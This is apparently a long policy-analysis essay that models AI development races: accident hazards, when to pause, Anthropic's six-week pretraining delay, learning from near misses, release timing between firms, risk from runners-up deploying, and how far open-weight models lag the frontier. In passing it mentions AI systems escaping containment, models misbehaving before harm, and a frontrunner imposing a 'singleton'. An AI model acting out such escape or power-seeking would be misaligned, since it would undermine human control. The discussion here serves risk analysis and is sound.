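Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants slower AI development so that safety research can keep up, and the effort test can include this. Suppose safety research lowers every accident rate at a rate σ, whatever the developers' speed, so that after t years the rates are exp(−σt) times what they would have been. If accidents are rare, adding up the risk over time gives a probability of about

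x<sup>b</sup>Σh/(xΣa + σ).

Starting from x = 1, a small increase in effort now raises the risk if

b > Σa/(Σa + σ).

Without safety research, the right-hand side is still 1. It falls to 0.5 if the completion rate is 0.30 a year and safety research also works at a rate of 0.30, which reduces danger by 26 percent each year.

A single developer with a completion rate of 0.30 and an accident rate of 0.03 has a risk of 9.1 percent without safety research and 4.8 percent with it. Doubling the developer's effort raises the 4.8 percent risk to 6.3 percent if the danger is all step hazard, but lowers it to 3.3 percent if the danger is all state hazard, even though less safety research gets done.

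When b is between 0 and 1, the most dangerous speed is an intermediate one. A very slow developer gives safety research time to work, and a very fast one finishes before much can go wrong. A modest slowdown from a very high speed can therefore increase the danger, even if a large one would reduce it.

### When another month does harm

Gan's value of a month, V, is negative when a month's delay adds more danger through exposure than it removes through knowledge.

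A shorter race is safer if state hazard is the only hazard, it is the same at every capability level, and safety knowledge grows at a steady rate. The hazard on any date then depends only on the date, so a lab that takes a month longer faces the same danger as the faster lab plus an extra month of it. This result does not hold if state hazard rises steeply with capability, because a slower lab reaches the most dangerous levels with more safety knowledge. When state hazard makes up three quarters of the full-speed danger in Gan's calibration, V is still about 7 percent a month for racing labs.

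V is also negative if safety research produces no knowledge. In an example from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a rule cuts capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power, which stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 30. If safety research produces no knowledge, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

A complete pause can help even then. If a lab stops for the first 12 months while its computing power quadruples, it later passes through the dangerous levels faster. Waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard and the faster passage removes 0.201, so the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the lab's existing model is by then too dangerous to keep for a year. The benefit also depends on step hazard being proportional to speed. If step hazard rose more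 than proportionally, the faster development after the pause could cancel the benefit.

The value of a pause also depends on its date when safety research does work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* calculates what a short pause saves per month as

mA − w,

where m is the knowledge gained per month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start of the baseline takeoff period, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. It becomes negative at month 15.9 of 18, when the current model is dangerous and little of the total hazard still lies ahead. If the lab moves its research computing power to safety during the pause, a pause remains worthwhile until month 16.7.

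### Why a short takeoff period breaks the calibration

Gan's calibration fails for takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months because no contest sensitivity, κ, then makes racing labs choose 50 percent research.

If the takeoff period lasts 9 months instead of 18 and the total risk is still 75 percent, each extra month of exposure adds more risk. At 50 percent research, exposure subtracts 6.4 percent a month from V, compared with 2.6 percent in the 18-month case. The benefit from knowledge is almost the same (11.0 percent in the 9-month case and 10.8 percent in the 18-month case), so V falls from 8.3 to about 4.6 percent.

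The shape of V changes too. In the 18-month case it is higher for faster labs, but in the 9-month case it peaks at 16 percent research and then declines. Gan could still choose κ so that a lab's hurdle equals V at 50 percent research. But another month would then be worth less than the hurdle to a slightly faster lab, which would speed up further, and more than the hurdle to a slightly slower lab, which would slow down further. The 50 percent share would be worse for a lab than any nearby share, so it could not be an equilibrium.

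Labs still race when the takeoff period is short. With κ at its baseline value, they put 95 percent of their computing power into research and finish in seven months, with a 77 percent risk of catastrophe. A shared rule would extend the seven months to 63 and lower the risk to about 10 percent.

### Pausing early or late

In many of the cases Bostrom analyzes, the best plan is to reach AGI capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." One reason to delay the pause until then is that stronger models may make safety research more productive.

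*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* looks for the best time to start a 12-month pause during which the lab moves its research computing power to safety. Without a pause, the risk is 75 percent in every row.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that is still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk with the best pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% |
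| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 27% |

Waiting brings a noticeable benefit only if safety research becomes more productive and early knowledge also loses much of its value. Even then, the best time to start comes early, before the lab has covered a fifth of the distance in capability.

The two analyses differ partly because they assume the danger arises at different times. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the AI risk comes at launch, so a finished system harms nobody until it is launched, and the drawback of waiting is that people keep dying of ordinary causes. In Gan's model, the system is dangerous while the lab has it. A long pause just before deployment therefore makes sense if developers can contain what they have built, but not if it could escape or someone could steal it.

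### A race too short to make safe

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also calculates a minimum length for a safe race. A regulator promises to keep the industry's hazard below 0.049 a month and to delay no capability by more than 12 months, roughly how long a foreign rival would need to catch up.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model has a state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. To meet the ceiling, safety research would have to halve this hazard about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety, so any plan needs at least about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of delay. It can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the baseline assumes.

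Gan describes a plan that works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the baseline. A lab spends the first year entirely on safety, then follows its original development schedule. Because the lab's computing power has quadrupled by then, capability research needs only an eighth of it, and the rest can go to safety. At 69 percent productivity, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. Customers get nothing until the takeoff period is over, so a company would be unlikely to adopt the plan voluntarily.

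### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

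The AI Futures Project expects the delay to affect the race much less. In its response, Lifland reports a median estimate that dangerous capabilities will arrive only two to three days later, though the project thinks that estimate is slightly too low. The delay applies to one training run, while other research and development continues.

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capability research. Lifland expects that keeping this up throughout the takeoff period would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model and finds that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because research continues with the previous model,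 which is only slightly worse.

Gan's baseline is a hypothetical period with a 75 percent risk. If every lab stopped capability research for the first six weeks, the risk would fall to about 71 percent. A delay of two and a half days would lower it by about a quarter of a percentage point. If one lab of three acted alone, the reductions would be about a third as large.

But the number of days gained does not measure how much safety work Anthropic does in the six weeks. If every lab in the same baseline raised the safety share of its computing power from 5 to 20 percent for six weeks, without delaying any capability, the risk would fall to about 73 percent. The short delay would reduce it much less. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

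In a winner-only model, this work is all that matters, and it matters only if it makes the winning system less likely to fail. If every developer's work is dangerous, better security also helps by preventing a thief from copying the weights, since the thief could then join the race.

A delay of a few days would also barely reduce Anthropic's chance of winning. In Gan's contest, falling six weeks behind two evenly matched rivals lowers a lab's chance from 33.3 to 31.1 percent, while falling two and a half days behind lowers it only to 33.2 percent. If Lifland's estimate is right, Anthropic would give up less by delaying, but also gain less time, than the six-week figure suggests.

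The two sides also disagree about how much time would be enough. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's hope that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China. He therefore thinks it would probably require an international agreement. How much extra time would help depends heavily on how productive safety research is. In the baseline of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a one-year pause at the start, with research computing power moved to safety, lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If safety research were half as productive and the full-speed risk were still 75 percent, the same pause would leave a risk of about 38 percent.

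## Learning how dangerous the technology is while racing

All the calculations so far assume that developers know their accident rates. In a real race they would have to learn them, partly by watching what happens to one another. Economists study this kind of problem as strategic experimentation, in which several players can each try an option of unknown quality and see the others' choices and results.

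### When the news is good

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) gives each of N players a safe option that pays s a year and a risky option that is either good for all of them or bad for all of them. If the risky option is good, a player who uses it full time has successes at random times, at a rate λ, and earns an average of g a year, which is more than s. If it is bad, it never pays anything. Oil companies exploring a site that may be barren are in roughly this position.

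The first success proves that the option is good, and everyone adopts it. Until then, players grow more pessimistic the longer they try without success. If they cooperate and discount the future at a rate r, they give up when the probability that the option is good falls to

rs/[(r + Nλ)(g − s) + rs].

With g = 2, s = 1 and λ = r, a lone player gives up at 33 percent. Three players who cooperate continue down to 20 percent, because a success would benefit all of them. If each of the three pursues only its own interests, they stop at 33 percent, the same as a lone player. Keller and colleagues prove this for the equilibrium in which all players behave alike. Each player free-rides, leaving the others to try because their results are as informative as its own.

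### When the news is bad

Accidents can show developers how dangerous a technology is. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) gives the example of aircraft batteries. After a series of incidents on Boeing's 787 in which lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires, Airbus went back to an older type of battery for its A350.

In the model, each of N players chooses how much to use an old machine, which costs s a year, and a new one, which costs nothing unless it breaks down. In the simplest version, a good machine never breaks down. A bad one breaks down at a rate h when a player uses it full time, and each breakdown costs that player L on average. The new machines are either all good or all bad, and a bad one costs more on average than the old machine (hL > s). The first breakdown shows that all the new machines are bad, so everyone returns to the old machine permanently.

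Let θ be the probability that the new machines are bad, and let K be the number of players using them, with part-time use counting as a fraction. As long as nothing breaks, θ changes at the rate

−Khθ(1 − θ).

The belief falls faster when more players use the new machine, and it stays where it is when nobody does.

Suppose the players cooperate and all use the new machine until something breaks. If it is good, they pay nothing. If it is bad, the first breakdown comes at the combined rate Nh. It costs each player L/N on average, followed by s a year forever, which is worth s/r at that moment. Discounting back to the start multiplies this by Nh/(r + Nh), so the expected cost per player is

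θ × Nh/(r + Nh) × (L/N + s/r).

Using the old machine throughout costs s/r. The new machine is the better choice when θ is below the cooperative cutoff,

s(r + Nh)/[h(rL + Ns)].

The table uses the values from Keller and Rady's illustration (r = 1, s = 2, L = 8 and h = 1). The middle columns describe the equilibrium in which all players behave alike.

| Players | Everyone uses the new machine full time if θ is below | Everyone uses it at least part of the time if θ is below | Cooperative cutoff |
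|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 33% | 46% | 50% |
| 3 | 31% | 47% | 57% |

The values in the second and third columns are lower than those in the fourth because the players free ride on each other's effort. When θ is 39 percent, three players each give the new machine about a quarter of their effort, so together they try it less than one player would alone.

The presence of other players also encourages each player to try the new machine, an effect absent from the good-news model. Two or three players start trying it at beliefs that would deter someone playing alone. If a period passes without bad news, the others become more confident and try the machine more, and the player who went first benefits from what they learn.

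Players do not always benefit from free riding. In the most unequal two-player equilibrium, one player tries the new machine first while the other waits. If nothing breaks, the player who waited has to try it next, and ends up worse off than the first player and no better off than if it had stayed with the old machine forever.

### The belief after a quiet period

Keller and Rady proved these results for breakdowns that cost one player money and do not end the game. The calculations in this part and the next four adapt their belief equation to a race with a shared catastrophe. These calculations are illustrations, not theorems about AI races.

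Suppose there is an even chance that a technology is dangerous. If it is, each developer's work causes a catastrophe at a rate of 0.1 a year, and if it isn't, the work is harmless. Three developers work for two years, a total of six developer-years, without a catastrophe.

If the technology is dangerous, the cumulative hazard is 6 × 0.1 = 0.6, and the chance of getting through those years is exp(−0.6), or 55 percent. If it is safe, the chance is 100 percent. By Bayes' rule, the belief after survival is

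(0.5 × 0.55)/(0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.35.

The probability that the technology is dangerous has fallen from 50 to about 35 percent. With only one developer working for two years, it would have fallen only to 45 percent. More generally, survival multiplies the odds of danger by exp(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard that a dangerous technology would have produced.

This evidence is expensive. At the start, there was a 23 percent chance (0.5 × 0.45) that the six developer-years would end in catastrophe. If θ<sub>0</sub> is the belief at the start and θ<sub>1</sub> the belief after survival, the chance of catastrophe along the way is

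(θ<sub>0</sub> − θ<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − θ<sub>1</sub>).

The accident rate does not appear in this formula, so lowering the belief from 50 to 10 percent through survival alone always carries a 44 percent chance of catastrophe, whether it takes five years or fifty. A lower accident rate only slows the learning. At a rate of 0.01 a year, six developer-years without an accident would lower the belief only from 50 to 48.5 percent.

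### Why quiet years encourage more effort

When the belief falls from 50 to 35 percent, the expected accident rate falls from 5 to 3.5 percent per developer-year, although nobody has made the work safer. This gives developers who were holding back less reason to do so. In Keller and Rady's three-player example, each player puts a quarter of its effort into the new machine when the belief is 39 percent, nearly half at 35 percent and all of it below 31 percent.

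Years without an accident can also bring a trailing developer back into a race. Suppose the completion rates are again 0.30 for the leader and 0.05 for the trailing developer, with enmity of 0.3 and no danger from deployment. Each developer's accident rate is 0.1 if the technology is dangerous and zero if it is safe. Staying then lowers the trailing developer's expected payoff by 0.052 if the technology is dangerous and raises it by 0.043 if it is safe. If the trailing developer thinks the two cases are equally likely, it does better to leave for good than to stay for good. It does better to stay if it puts the chance that the technology is dangerous below 45 percent, and two years of the leader's work without an accident are enough to lower its estimate that far.

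If it can choose when to return, it should wait even longer, for almost five years, until the belief has fallen to 38 percent. This is also free riding, because it learns from the leader's work while it waits. About four in five such races would be over by then.

Developers can reasonably become more confident after a quiet period, because survival is evidence of safety. But even a dangerous technology has a 55 percent chance of producing the same six quiet developer-years. In that case, their added confidence would lead them to work harder on something just as dangerous as before.

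### When nobody can learn from the breakdown

In Keller and Rady's model, a breakdown is useful because everyone can switch back to the old machine afterwards. In their example, a single player would use the new machine if θ were below 40 percent, but only below 25 percent if switching back were impossible. Between 25 and 40 percent, the player is willing to try it only because they can stop after the first failure. A catastrophe that ends the race removes that option, so developers should be more cautious about learning by trying than players in the model.

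A developer then learns from its rivals' work only by seeing that everyone has survived it. To interpret that survival, it has to know how much dangerous work its rivals have done. If two of the three developers had secretly paused, two years without a catastrophe would provide two developer-years of evidence instead of six. The probability that the technology is dangerous should then be put at 45 percent, but a developer that assumed everyone was working would put it at 35 percent.

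Waiting also protects a developer much less in the shared version than in the original model, where a player that stays with the old machine loses nothing when a rival's new one fails. If one of the three developers in the shared version waits for two years while the others work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 23 to 16 percent, and the developer that waits is still exposed to all of the remaining risk. It also learns less, because the belief falls only to 40 percent.

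In Keller and Rady's model, players have more reason to experiment because a period without accidents can persuade others to join in. In a race, the same effect may even become a reason for restraint, because a more confident rival is a stronger competitor for the prize and an additional source of accidents. Whether it does would depend on enmity and on the accident ratios.

### When only deployment is dangerous

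In a winner-only model, the absence of accidents during rivals' work before deployment is not evidence that the technology is safe. An unsafe system does no harm until its developer deploys it, so years without an accident are equally likely whether the system is safe or not. Developers who start out believing there is a 50 percent chance that it is safe will still believe that after two years, or after twenty, unless they learn something from tests.

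Developers may not know which kind of danger they face. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that the work is dangerous, at the same 0.1 a year, a 25 percent chance that only deployment is, and a 50 percent chance that neither is. After six quiet developer-years, the first probability has fallen to 15 percent but the second has risen to 28 percent, so deployment is now the larger worry. A good safety record during development is a reason to worry less about development, but it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence that deployment is safe.

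### Near misses

A laboratory may notice a leak before anyone is infected, and an AI company may catch a model doing something it shouldn't before any harm is done. Such near misses provide evidence without a catastrophe. They fit the second version of Keller and Rady's model, in which even a good machine occasionally breaks down, better than a catastrophe does. In that version, one breakdown makes players more pessimistic but doesn't prove that the machine is bad, and players who were confident enough beforehand carry on.

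Suppose a dangerous technology produces 0.5 near misses per developer-year and a safe one produces 0.1. Each near miss multiplies the odds that the technology is dangerous by 0.5/0.1, or 5. Each developer-year multiplies them by exp(−0.4), in addition to the effect of surviving. The table gives the belief that the technology is dangerous after the same six developer-years without a catastrophe.

| Near misses in six developer-years | Probability that the technology is dangerous |
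|---|---|
| Nobody records them | 35% |
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 3 | 86% |

One near miss is reassuring here, because a dangerous technology would have produced three on average. The number of near misses is much more informative than survival alone, and counting them adds no danger to work that is going on anyway. But how to interpret that number depends on the two rates, which developers of a new technology would have to guess.

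Learning how dangerous the technology is also depends on developers telling each other about their near misses. If each knows only about its own, a developer that has had none in two years puts the danger at 20 percent, and a developer that has had one puts it at 55 percent. If only one of the three developers has had a near miss, sharing the records would bring all three estimates to 20 percent.

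If a catastrophe would harm every developer, each has some reason to publish its near misses, because frightened rivals work more carefully or more slowly. A developer might also prefer to keep a clean safety record private, since publishing it could reassure rivals. Fear of how regulators and customers would react gives it reason to do the opposite, hiding near misses and publicizing a clean record. None of the models above includes this fear.

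### Two AI firms deciding when to release

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model competition between two AI companies and prove results about it. The danger in their model comes from releasing a system, and either company's release can cause harm.

The model has two firms and two periods. Each firm's system is unsafe with probability u, and a correlation ρ, from 0 to 1, measures how far the two systems share flaws. A firm can release its system in the first period, and everyone then learns whether it is safe. If it is unsafe, the firm pays for the damage and withdraws the system, and no further harm follows. A firm that waits can run a beta test, which detects an unsafe system with probability β and never raises a false alarm. If one firm releases a safe system first, it keeps a share k of the market, more than half, when the second firm enters.

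To keep the formulas short, suppose both periods count equally and an unsafe release costs a firm as much as a safe one earns in a period, which is worth 1. Releasing in the first period then brings an expected immediate loss of 2u − 1 when u is above one half. (Below one half it is profitable at once, and both firms release.) The head start is worth

(1 − u)(1 − u + ρu)(k − ½),

which is the chance that both systems are safe, multiplied by the extra market share.

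If the test is perfect, an early release reveals nothing that the test would not, so the two firms together would earn most by waiting. But both release early if the head start is worth more than the loss. If the head start is worth between half the loss and all of it, there are two equilibria. Either both firms wait, or both release early because each expects the other to. Releasing together halves the loss each firm bears. Choi and colleagues attribute the second outcome to fear of missing out. With u = 54 percent, the loss is 0.08.

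| First firm's market share, k | Correlation, ρ | Value of head start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0.02 | Both wait |
| 80% | 0 | 0.06 | Both wait, or both release early |
| 80% | 1 | 0.14 | Both release early |

Shared flaws make early release more likely. If one system is safe, the other probably is too, so each firm expects a competitor in the second period and wants to release first.

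Firms can also be too reluctant to release early. Suppose their systems have identical flaws (ρ = 1), u is 59 percent, k is 60 percent and the test detects 80 percent of unsafe systems. If one firm releases early, it expects a profit of 0.066, and its rival, which watches and then decides, expects 0.164. If neither does, each expects 0.099. Each firm would prefer the other to go first, so neither releases early, although one early release would raise their combined expected profit from 0.198 to 0.230.

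If the test is better, detecting 95 percent of unsafe systems, and the risk u is slightly lower, at 53 percent, the same firms both release early. Each then expects 0.205, but would have expected 0.209 if both had waited.

As u rises above one half, the typical problem changes from premature entry to too little entry. When u is above about 73 percent, neither firm enters early, and their joint profit is as high as it can be. A larger advantage for the first firm can turn too little entry into premature entry, but only when u is below two thirds.

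"Too little" here means less than would maximize the firms' combined profit. Choi and colleagues also show that when the two periods count equally and the damage to society is large enough, society is best off if neither firm releases early. In that case, the free riding that lowers the firms' profit would benefit everyone else. They suggest making firms liable for more of the damage, supporting open AI models to reduce the advantage of being first, and regulating releases directly where these measures are not enough.

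These results depend on the firms surviving a failure. The watching firm's expected payoff is 0.164 because a rival's failure does it no harm and it learns from that failure to stay out. If the failure harmed the watching firm as much as the firm that caused it, the watching firm's expected payoff would be −0.43, and it would much prefer that its rival keep testing.

### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology, such as generative AI, that may turn out to have very harmful uses. They model adoption, not a race to develop the technology. In their model, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot give it up after a disaster, so it is best to adopt gradually and leave the sectors with the largest potential damage until last.

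The belief that a disaster will come follows the same equation as in *Breakdowns*, except that how fast it changes doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology. In the example, the belief starts at 20 percent, and a disaster, if there is going to be one, arrives after 20 years on average. The belief therefore falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40, even if hardly anyone has adopted the technology. The best plan is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, reaching full adoption after about 40 years.

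If the new technology improves faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years. This is because in the model a better technology also does more damage when people misuse it, and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The result holds when the damage from a disaster is larger than what the technology produces. When the damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

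Without regulation, firms adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax set separately for each sector could correct this, and that temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors would at least help.

Acemoglu and Lensman's case for patience applies to a technology race only if people learn about the danger as time passes, even when developers stop working. If accidents come from developers' work, a complete pause stops both the danger and the learning. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that the technology was dangerous would still think so when the pause ended, unless developers had used the time for safety research or tests. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption that learning comes with time by arguing that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread.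 They leave the case in which early use raises the risk or speeds up the learning for future work.

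## Deployment by runners-up after the first transformative system

A transformative AI system is one that could take over most scientific and technical work. When one developer deploys such a system safely, its rivals learn that it can be done, but they are still building their own, and nothing like a patent stops them from finishing. Winner-only models and the two-clock model nevertheless assume that the first completion ends the race, as it does when the prize is a patent.

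### Five deployments instead of one

Suppose five developers each finish a system, and each system has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe when deployed. If only the first deployment matters, the risk is 5 percent. If all five deploy and the failures are independent, the chance that none causes a catastrophe is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77.4 percent, so the total risk is 22.6 percent. To bring the total down to 5 percent, each developer would have to cut its own risk to about 1 percent.

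Later deployers may be safer than the first because they can copy methods that worked. They may also be more reckless, and a single reckless deployer makes a large difference.

| Deployment failure probabilities of the five | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 5% each | 22.6% |
| 5% for the first, then a fifth lower each time | 15.7% |
| 5% for the first, then half as much each time | 9.4% |
| 5% for the first four, 20% for the last | 34.8% |

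If the first deployment carries a 5 percent risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk never exceeds 9.7 percent, however many developers follow. If every deployment carries a 5 percent risk, the total keeps rising and reaches 64 percent with twenty deployers.

These figures assume independent failures, but systems built with the same methods may share the same flaws. Suppose the five designs have some chance of being so alike that they all work or all fail, and otherwise fail independently. For two systems, this chance is the correlation in Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's model. Each system's risk is still 5 percent. The effect on the total depends on whether working systems can contain a failed one.

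| Chance that all five share one fate | Risk if any failure is a catastrophe | Risk if it takes at least three failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.6% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 13.8% | 2.6% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Shared methods make the world safer if a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, because one system's success is then good evidence that the others will succeed too. But they are dangerous when a catastrophe requires several failures at once, because the systems that should have contained the first failure also fail.

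### When the first success does not stop the others

In the two-developer example, the winner-only risk was 11.4 percent. If the trailing developer also deploys eventually, with its 20 percent chance of failure, the total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 percent. The difference is larger when every developer's work is dangerous. Each developer then has to reach its own finish without an accident, and the chance that both do is the product of their separate chances:

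(0.30/0.31) × (0.05/0.07) = 0.69.

The risk is 31 percent when runners-up also deploy, compared with 7.9 percent when the first completion ended the race. With both kinds of danger, the risk rises from 18.4 to 50 percent.

The neutrality result also no longer holds. Developers with a common accident ratio of 0.1 created a total risk of 9.1 percent however many there were, but only because the first to finish stopped the others. If all of them continue to the end, the total risk is 17 percent with two developers and 38 percent with five.

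A first success therefore ends the risk only if, before the next system arrives, it ensures either that nobody deploys an unsafe system or that such a system can no longer do catastrophic harm. Both take time. Suppose that in the winner-only example, the first developer to succeed needs a fixed period to set up complete protection, and the other developer deploys if it finishes before then.

| Time needed for protection | Total risk |
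|---|---|
| None | 11.4% |
| 2 years | 13.4% |
| 10 years | 18.6% |
| Never complete | 28.0% |

Two years add little risk here because the trailing developer is slow. If it had the leader's completion rate, the two years would raise the risk from 15 to 21 percent.

### A problem with a second phase

*Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* builds on a scenario Karnofsky set out in 2022, in which a company called Magma expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year. It has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. Magma could cause a catastrophe by deploying a dangerous system, which Karnofsky calls action risk. But if it holds back, someone less careful may deploy one instead, which is inaction risk.

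In the first of Karnofsky's three phases, Magma tries to make a system that is both transformative and safe. If it succeeds, phase 2 begins, in which less careful developers may still deploy dangerous systems and Magma has to use its own systems to reduce that risk. Phase 3 begins when the worldwide risk from misaligned systems is low, though people could still misuse safe ones. An international monitoring agency works alongside Magma throughout.

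In phase 2, Magma also has to keep improving its AI, because its protection depends on having better systems than the careless developers. Methods that kept one generation safe may not work on the next, so Magma faces action risk again with each generation. Karnofsky thinks the position would be nerve-wracking even if safety required only about 10 percent more effort, because so many others could skip that effort.

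One of the reply's two forecasters gives Magma a 25 percent chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and the other gives it 56 percent. The first expects that doubling the effort spent on reducing risk would change the risk by only 3 percent of its value, and the second expects a change of only 0.4 percent. If the first deployment is anywhere near this dangerous, runners-up add less risk, because a catastrophe is more likely to have happened before they deploy. Four runners-up that each carry a 5 percent risk would add 17.6 percentage points to the total if the first deployment's risk is 5 percent, but only about 10 points if it is 44 percent.

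### Stopping later developers by force of advantage

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) describes how a large lead could help a developer stop the others. A safe system might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, so a developer with close rivals could not use it and stay ahead. A frontrunner with a big enough lead could, and before its rivals caught up it might bring about a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The singleton could then permanently prevent unsafe launches. A dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would an arrangement of this kind that many people shaped together.

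Nuclear weapons are a serious obstacle to stopping runners-up by force. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI will not give any state a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against one. A first strike would be extremely complex and impossible to test in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. If that is right, the leading state could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival to shut down its laboratories, though it might still be able to stop companies at home or in countries without nuclear weapons.

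Trying to gain a decisive advantage could also be dangerous before anyone succeeds. Mueller, in the same volume, points out that governments act on what they believe. If a state thought its rival was about to gain one, it might attack first, even if Fearon is right that no such advantage is possible.

### Making later failures harmless

A first system could also help people defend themselves without its developer having to control anyone. In Karnofsky's scenario, Magma's systems find and repair security holes, watch for signs of dangerous AI and compete with it economically. This leaves a badly designed later system with fewer ways to gain power.

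Having more safe systems than dangerous ones is enough only if defence is affordable. Bostrom imagines a microorganism that is cheap to engineer but prohibitively expensive to protect against. If many independent groups could make it, one of them would probably release it eventually, by accident or on purpose.

Early evidence from software is mixed. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at about $1,000 per release. Publishing a fix can therefore reveal the flaw to attackers while most users are still exposed. Yet The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the AI platform Hugging Face used an earlier version, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during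 a breach. The company's chief, Clem Delangue, expects such systems to prevent millions of other attacks. A critic in the same article, Papadatos, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

Defence also works badly if the defending systems share the attacker's flaw. Bostrom warns that systems copied from one template may all go wrong in the same way, so having many of them does not guarantee that some will stay under human control.

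### Agreeing on limits

Developers and governments could instead agree that nobody will deploy a system that fails certain tests. Magma's success might make this easier by showing which safety methods work and providing AI that can monitor compliance.

Vaynman and Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, explain why ordinary arms control is a poor fit for AI. Nuclear facilities are few and visible, but the civilian and military uses of AI are often the same, so inspectors would have to look closely at military and commercial secrets. States are unlikely to allow this. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to gain access to government contracts and profitable markets.

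A cartel like this could make military competition less opaque, but a civilian system could meet every rule about being recognisably civilian and still be unsafe enough to cause a catastrophe. The cartel would also need a safety standard and a way to deal with developers outside it. In Karnofsky's scenario, governments could, as a last resort, suppress dangerous projects by cyberattack or the threat of military force. Fearon's objection applies again if the target is a nuclear power.

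Limits on deployment also come too late once a system's weights are public, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model after its developer signs an agreement. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing models for cyber risk reportedly did not cover open-source models in August 2026.

### How far behind the runners-up are

All three routes depend on how much time the leader has. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Several of Epoch AI's measurements, and one by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), concern open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves.

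| Who trails the frontier | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, overall, October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, overall, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, cyber abilities, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight models, cyber abilities, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models, overall, since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
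| Open models that run on a home computer's graphics card | A year or less | Epoch AI |

The gap isn't clearly closing. AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cyber capability, so by its measure the followers have narrowed the gap. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the overall gap widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

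The four-month lag can also be misleading. The overall gap in early 2026 was 8 points on the index, and the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes almost seven months. The two estimates can differ because the frontier moves in jumps. The open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed the previous November. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. Developers also have unreleased models, so the leaders' advantage may be larger than any of these measurements.

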